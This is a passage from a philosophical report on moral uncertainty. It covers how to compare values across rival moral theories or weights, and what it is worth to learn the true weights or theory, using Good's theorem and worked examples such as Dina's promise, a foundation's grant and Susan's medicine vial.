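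Tarsney thinks that even if a theory doesn't explain its weights, Simone could still make rough comparisons, because the second theory plausibly assigns at least as much value as utilitarianism does to the welfare of the badly off, and no more to that of the well-off. In Dina's case, the version with w = 0.6 would assign at least as much value to respect as the other version does, and no more to welfare. Her average exchange rate would then be between about 0.43 and 0.875 points of welfare for a point of respect. She should keep the promise if breaking it would do less than about 4.3 units of good, and break it if the good would be more than 8.75 units. Breaking it would do 8 units of good, so rough comparisons don't settle her choice.

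Tarsney discusses people who are sure that pleasure and beauty both matter but unsure of their relative weight. He says there is hope, but no guarantee, that the theories' explanations will provide a precise comparison.

A rule for handling risk can also work without a shared unit of value. In Tarsney's example, David thinks an absolute prohibition applies whenever he is more than 50 per cent confident that an act would violate it. He can save ten people by killing Thomas, who may be threatening them innocently. Suppose David is 70 per cent confident that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60 per cent confident that morality forbids killing innocent threats. His credence that the killing would violate a prohibition is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so his rule permits the killing. The rule handles both his moral and his factual doubts without measuring how wrong anything is.

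### Carr's three theories and two fixed outcomes

Jennifer Carr has objected that agreements between theories can conflict. In her example, three theories agree in pairs, but the agreements produce inconsistent exchange rates. The following theories, which aren't Carr's, show how this can happen.

| Theory | What it values | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Respect and welfare | 1 respect = 1 welfare |
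| B | Welfare and fairness | 1 welfare = 1 fairness |
| C | Fairness and respect | 1 respect = 2 fairness |

No two of these theories conflict directly, since each compares a different pair of values. Suppose a point of welfare is worth 1 on both A and B. Then a point of respect is worth 1 on A and a point of fairness is worth 1 on B. If a point of fairness is also worth 1 on C, a point of respect is worth 2 on C. But it is worth only 1 on A, so C can't match B on fairness and A on respect.

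Tarsney requires the exchange rates to be consistent, so he could refuse to compare the three theories. But someone with no credence in C could compare A with B, and it would be odd if a tiny credence in C made that comparison impossible. Dina's case is even simpler than Carr's, because her two versions already conflict. If they agree about respect, they disagree about welfare.

Carr's own method leaves theories out, but the actual moral utility function still needs a scale. Since it has no natural zero or unit, she proposes fixing the values of two outcomes, for instance at 0 and 1, and measuring everything else against them. She suggests it doesn't matter which two outcomes we choose. This is right for a single known function, because the choice changes the numbers but not the ratios between differences in value.

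The choice of which outcome is worth 1 does matter when the function is uncertain, as this report's own calculation for Dina's case shows. The calculation assigns 0 to an outcome with no respect and no welfare. If the outcome worth 1 contains only one point of welfare, Dina should keep the promise, by 8.75 to 8. If it contains only one point of respect, she should break it, by 18.7 to 10. If it contains both, she should keep the promise when it has more than 4⅓ points of welfare for each point of respect, and break it when it has fewer.

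AlexMennen made a similar point in 2013 about a person's own preferences, in an example that Tomasik quotes. You prefer B to A and C to B, and you think it equally likely that C's advantage over A is twice B's or ten times B's. You can have B for certain or take a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A. If you set A at 0 and B at 1, the lottery's expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, so you should take it. If you instead set A at 0 and C at 1, the lottery's expected value is 0.2 and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so you should take B.

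Fixing an outcome's value at 1 treats it as equally valuable on every hypothesis. If we measured everything by the length of the king's foot without knowing that length, an average length in these units would partly reflect our uncertainty about the size of his foot.

Carr could reply that Dina should choose outcomes whose values she is sure of. That is good advice, but it makes her method depend on the same kind of agreement as Tarsney's. Dina must also be certain which of the two outcomes is better. She couldn't use keeping the promise and breaking it, for example, because her versions rank them differently.

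### Where the uncertainty comes from

Aboodi accepts that averaging is unproblematic once a person has credences in value functions with a common unit, but he questions how anyone could be justified in having such credences. He begins with Extani, who doesn't know whether to eat fish because he is undecided between Ross's theory and Peter Singer's. Extani*, who has the same doubt but doesn't think about theories, finds a blog in which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of a function F₁, and a lost manuscript in which Ross recommends the same for a function F₂.

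Thinking about functions instead of theories hasn't helped Extani*. He still can't justifiably average the two functions, because he has no reason to think that 1 on Singer's scale is as much as 1 on Ross's. Aboodi expects this difficulty to be typical when people are uncertain because they trust different experts or disagree with their peers.

Inti is unsure whether to eat fish because she doubts one of her own intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this reflects an unjustified bias towards her own species. If the intuition is right, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, with morally neutral acts at 0. If it is wrong, she rates eating at −6 and avoiding at −1, using the same unit. With credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish.

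Aboodi thinks this can be legitimate because Inti formed both hypotheses herself and kept the same unit in mind throughout. She is confident that the frustration of missing a meal she craves is equally bad on both hypotheses, so she rates avoiding the fish at −1 on each. He doesn't think such agreement is essential, but Inti does need some reason for her scale. If the frustration were less than 40 per cent as bad on the second hypothesis as on the first, and the ratio between eating and avoiding stayed the same, she should eat the fish.

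He also thinks he can improve Tarsney's method and avoid Carr's objection by requiring that a person's evidence support the agreement between theories. In the example with theories A, B and C, a person would ask which agreements she had reason to accept, instead of assuming that every shared value has the same importance.

Makins proposes a way to find a scale even for people like Extani*. Dina would ask herself how much she would want to keep the promise if w were 0.2, and how much if w were 0.6. Both are strengths of one person's desire, so she doesn't have to compare the scales of two functions. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that we can't meaningfully compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins replies that we seem to do this all the time, for example when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy.

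The results of Makins's method depend on how much Dina cares about morality. If discovering that promises matter a great deal would move her only slightly, then on his method she should give that possibility little influence. Makins accepts this because he is asking what would best satisfy her preferences, and others may still criticise those preferences on moral grounds. But someone who wants to know how much is morally at stake needs a different scale.

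Aboodi's cases suggest that the source of Dina's uncertainty may matter more than whether we call her hypotheses theories or versions. If she took w = 0.2 from one book and w = 0.6 from another, she is in much the same position as Extani*, although both books defend pluralism. If her own intuitions conflict, she may be able to tell how they differ. Perhaps the importance of the strangers' needs seems the same to her throughout, and only the promise seems more or less binding. She can then hold the value of welfare fixed, and she should keep the promise.

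The same can be true of a person divided between theories. Suppose Ella doubts pluralism only because she sometimes suspects that promises have no importance of their own, and she always gives the strangers' needs the same weight. She can then measure utilitarianism and pluralism by the value of welfare, as Clara measures her theories by the value of pleasure. Ella would have a common unit for two theories, while Dina might have none for two versions of one theory if she relied on the two books.

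## The value of learning the weights and of learning the true theory

Carl and Dina are both about to break a promise, and each thinks there is a good chance that this is wrong. They could act now or think longer first. Thinking longer is worth the trouble only if they can expect to choose better afterwards. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. It is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now.

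MacAskill and colleagues introduce the idea with an ice-cream seller called Jonny, who has fifty cones and can rent a stall for $10. If he rents it, he will make $1 on each cone if the day is sunny but sell none if it rains. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely. If he rents the stall without knowing the weather, he can expect to make 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. With a perfect forecast, he would stay at home on rainy days and could expect 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20. The forecast is therefore worth $5 to him. If he would rent the stall whatever the forecast, the forecast would be worth nothing, apart from any peace of mind it gave him.

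### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer to act on a probability that takes more of our evidence into account. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who conditionalizes. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces a similar argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version before Good, in a note he never published.

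Suppose someone might learn any one of E₁ to Eₙ. If she chooses now, the most she can expect is the highest value, over all her options a, of

Cr(E₁) × EV(a given E₁) + … + Cr(Eₙ) × EV(a given Eₙ).

If she learns first, she can expect

Cr(E₁) × [highest EV given E₁] + … + Cr(Eₙ) × [highest EV given Eₙ].

In the first case, she must choose one option whatever the result, while in the second she can choose the best option for each result. She can still choose the same one every time, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. It is higher if she gives some credence to a result after which her present choice would no longer be one of the best.

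*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the theorem. Gathering the evidence must not itself make the agent worse off, and she must face the same decision whether or not she gathers it. She must conditionalize on what she learns and then choose an option with the highest expected value. In each possibility, exactly one of the things she might learn must be true, and she must learn that one. The theorem also fails under some theories of rational choice, such as evidential decision theory.

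Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only what she can expect in advance. Pettigrew stresses that true evidence can mislead, and Alan's friend is a good example. Alan started out evenly divided between w = 0.2 and w = 0.6, and his friend is right two-thirds of the time. If the weight is really 0.2, there is a 1/3 chance that her opinion will lead him to keep his promise when he should break it, which is a loss of 4.4. If the weight is 0.6, there is a 2/3 chance that she will save him from a mistake of 2.8. Asking her is therefore worth

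0.5 × 2/3 × 2.8 − 0.5 × 1/3 × 4.4 = 0.2.

Some moral learning doesn't meet Good's conditions. If Alan thinks of fairness for the first time, he isn't conditionalizing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new idea will improve his choices. Vague intuitions are less of a problem, because *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to evidence that favours some hypotheses over others by a given ratio without making anything certain.

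### Paying for moral information

MacAskill and colleagues propose valuing moral information the way we value a weather forecast. They count an argument, an intuition, an experience or anything else as moral information if it should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim.

In the main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, she expects to provide 100,000 extra years of healthy life, at $100 each. If she gives it to campaigns for cage-free eggs, each $100 will let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year. She has credence 0.99 that this does no good, and 0.01 that each hen's cage-free year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The second grant therefore has an expected value of 38,000 healthy human years, so for now she should choose the first.

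If she learned that the hens matter, she could switch to a grant worth 3.8 million healthy years, a gain of 3.7 million. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of this, so perfect information is worth 37,000 healthy years to her. Buying that many would cost her $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer before she gives away the $10 million.

She can't get perfect information, but she could look into what philosophers have concluded about animals. The value of doing so depends heavily on how often she thinks philosophers are right.

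| Reliability of the answer | Value in healthy years | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 37,000 | $3.7 million |
| 90 per cent | about 23,000 | $2.3 million |
| 75 per cent | about 3,000 | $0.3 million |
| 70 per cent | 0 | nothing |

At 70 per cent, she would fund malaria nets even if the philosophers favoured the hens, because that answer would raise the second grant's expected value to only about 87,000 healthy years. Similarly, the opinion of Alan's friend would be worth 1.04 to him if she were right 90 per cent of the time, but nothing at 60 per cent.

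In another example, a student is choosing between law, which would let her help her family, and charity work, which would save strangers' lives. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the view that they matter equally. Law has an expected value of 660 and charity work 595. Knowing the right ratio would be worth 467, so she should be willing to give up just over sixteen years of a forty-year career to learn it. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend that she study ethics for that long. A few years might teach her most of what she needs, just as Jonny might find the forecast online for free.

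Both characters are certain that consequentialism is true and unsure only how much some individuals' interests count relative to others'. MacAskill and colleagues describe them as divided between moral views, but we could also describe them as unsure about the weights in one view.

It is hard to know how reliable ethical study is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often past study changed their minds, and how much difference this made to the expected value of their decisions. They credit Christian Tarsney with the objection that someone who often changes her mind may just be overconfident each time. They accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also stops people changing their minds when they should.

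### What Beth, Dina and Carl could gain

Aird thought this method doesn't apply straightforwardly to Alan, who is certain of his combined theory. But he allowed in a note that we can still ask how valuable it would be for Alan to reflect on how best to interpret the theory, if we treat him as uncertain about its contents.

He gave no numbers, but we can calculate them for the choice between keeping the promise and helping the strangers. Beth, Dina and Carl all rate breaking the promise at 4.8 and keeping it at 4. Suppose each could have perfect information before choosing. Dina would learn her theory's true weight, and Carl would learn which of his two theories is true. If Dina learned w = 0.2, she would break the promise, which would be worth 6.4. If she learned w = 0.6, she would keep it, which would be worth 6. If Carl learned that the respect-only theory is true, he would keep the promise,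 which would be worth 10. If he learned that the welfare-only theory is true, he would break it, which would be worth 8.

| Agent | Choosing now | Choosing with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Dina | 4.8 | 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Carl | 4.8 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 | 4.0 |

These figures, like the earlier ones for this choice, assume weights that add up to 1, and a different unit would change them. On this scale, a point of welfare is worth 0.6 on average to all three. Dina should therefore accept a delay that reduces other people's welfare by up to about 2.3 points in order to learn the weight, and Carl should accept one that reduces it by up to about 6.7 points to learn which theory is true.

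The value of information is zero for Beth because it depends on a person's own credences, and she is certain. If the true weight is 0.6, she is about to make a mistake of 2.8, and a friend who suspected this might well urge her to think again.

Dina and Carl differ because of the size of their possible mistakes. By their own estimates, Dina has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong by 2.8, and Carl a 40 per cent chance of being wrong by 10. Perfect information would remove these risks, so it is worth 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 to Dina and 0.4 × 10 = 4 to Carl. Their ratings of the two options are averages, which don't show how far apart the possibilities are.

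Suppose Carl could get partial evidence about which theory is true, and it was equally likely to lower his credence in the respect-only theory to 0.2 or raise it to 0.6. He would then rate both options exactly as Dina would after learning her weight, so this evidence would also be worth 1.4 to him. But he would still not know which theory was true, and finding out would be worth another 2.6 on average. In this sense, everything Dina could learn about her weight is equivalent to only part of what Carl could learn. As Pettigrew explains, Hosiasson also proved that, under the same assumptions, more informative evidence is always worth at least as much as less informative evidence. Perfect information is therefore worth at least as much to Carl as to Dina in any choice they both face.

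Learning which theory is true will sometimes be worth much more than learning the weights. If breaking the promise would do 20 units of good, breaking it would be better at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.6, so Dina would gain nothing by learning the weight. Carl would still gain 4, since on the respect-only theory no amount of good could justify breaking a promise.

Learning which theory is true is not always more valuable than learning what a theory says. A pluralist with credence 0.6 in w = 0.01 and 0.4 in w = 0.985 also has an average weight of 0.4, and learning the true weight would be worth about 3.9 to her. Someone divided between utilitarianism and pluralism with w = 0.3 would gain nothing in the original choice from learning which theory is true, because she should break the promise on either theory. The value of learning depends on whether different options are best under the different possibilities,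 and by how much.

A good compromise can also make learning less valuable. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one human patient, two sick chimpanzees and a single vial of medicine. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzees' welfare doesn't matter and that it matters as much as a human's. If their welfare doesn't matter, giving the whole vial to the human is worth 100 and splitting it is worth 99. If their welfare does matter, giving the vial to the chimpanzees is worth 200 and splitting it is worth 199. MacAskill stipulates that Susan can't learn more about the value of chimpanzees. But even perfect information would be worth only 1, because splitting the medicine is nearly the best option either way. If she couldn't split it, the information would be worth 50.

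The answer may affect other choices besides this promise. If Dina expects to face ten similar choices, learning the weight now would be worth 14 to her. This may be the best reason to think about how much promises matter, even if no single promise would justify the effort.

### When there may be no weight to find

Gita, who thinks that every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is permissible and none is correct, shouldn't pay anything to learn the exact weight, because even an omniscient adviser could only tell her that there isn't one. She could still gain from evidence about the limits of the permissible range.

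Indeterminate weights are also a problem for Good's theorem. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't generalise to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide.

Suppose Gita can take a morning or an afternoon train, and thinks her friend is equally likely to be home at either time. If her friend is in when she arrives, she will keep her promise, which scores 10 on respect. Otherwise she will help some strangers, which scores 8.5 on welfare in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. Both trains have the same average score on respect, but the morning train has a higher average on welfare, so it is better on every permissible weight.

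Gita could phone first to ask whether her friend will be in that morning or that afternoon. Whatever the answer, she would then be choosing between keeping her promise and helping the strangers, and neither would be definitely better. She could therefore permissibly take the afternoon train in either case. A free phone call might lead her to do that, although before the call it was definitely the worse plan. Bradley and Steele favour decision theories that merely permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it. On such a theory, Gita may refuse to phone but doesn't have to.

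Suppose Dina comes to think that Gita may be right. She has credence 0.5 that every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is permissible, and 0.25 in each of the exact weights 0.2 and 0.6. She averages as Hal did and gets a weight on respect between 0.3 and 0.5, so for now she may either keep the promise or break it. If she would otherwise break it, perfect information has a 25 per cent chance of preventing a mistake of 2.8, so it is worth 0.7. If she would otherwise keep it, the information has the same chance of preventing a mistake of 4.4, so it is worth 1.1. If the weight is indeterminate, she makes no definite mistake either way, so learning this gives her no definite gain.

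She should also become less willing to continue if she finds nothing. Suppose she would otherwise break the promise. Suppose also that a month of careful thought has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the exact weight if there is one, and will reveal nothing if there isn't. The first month is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If it reveals nothing, her credence that there is an exact weight falls from 1/2 to 1/6, so a second month that is just as likely to reveal the weight if there is one would be worth only about 0.19.
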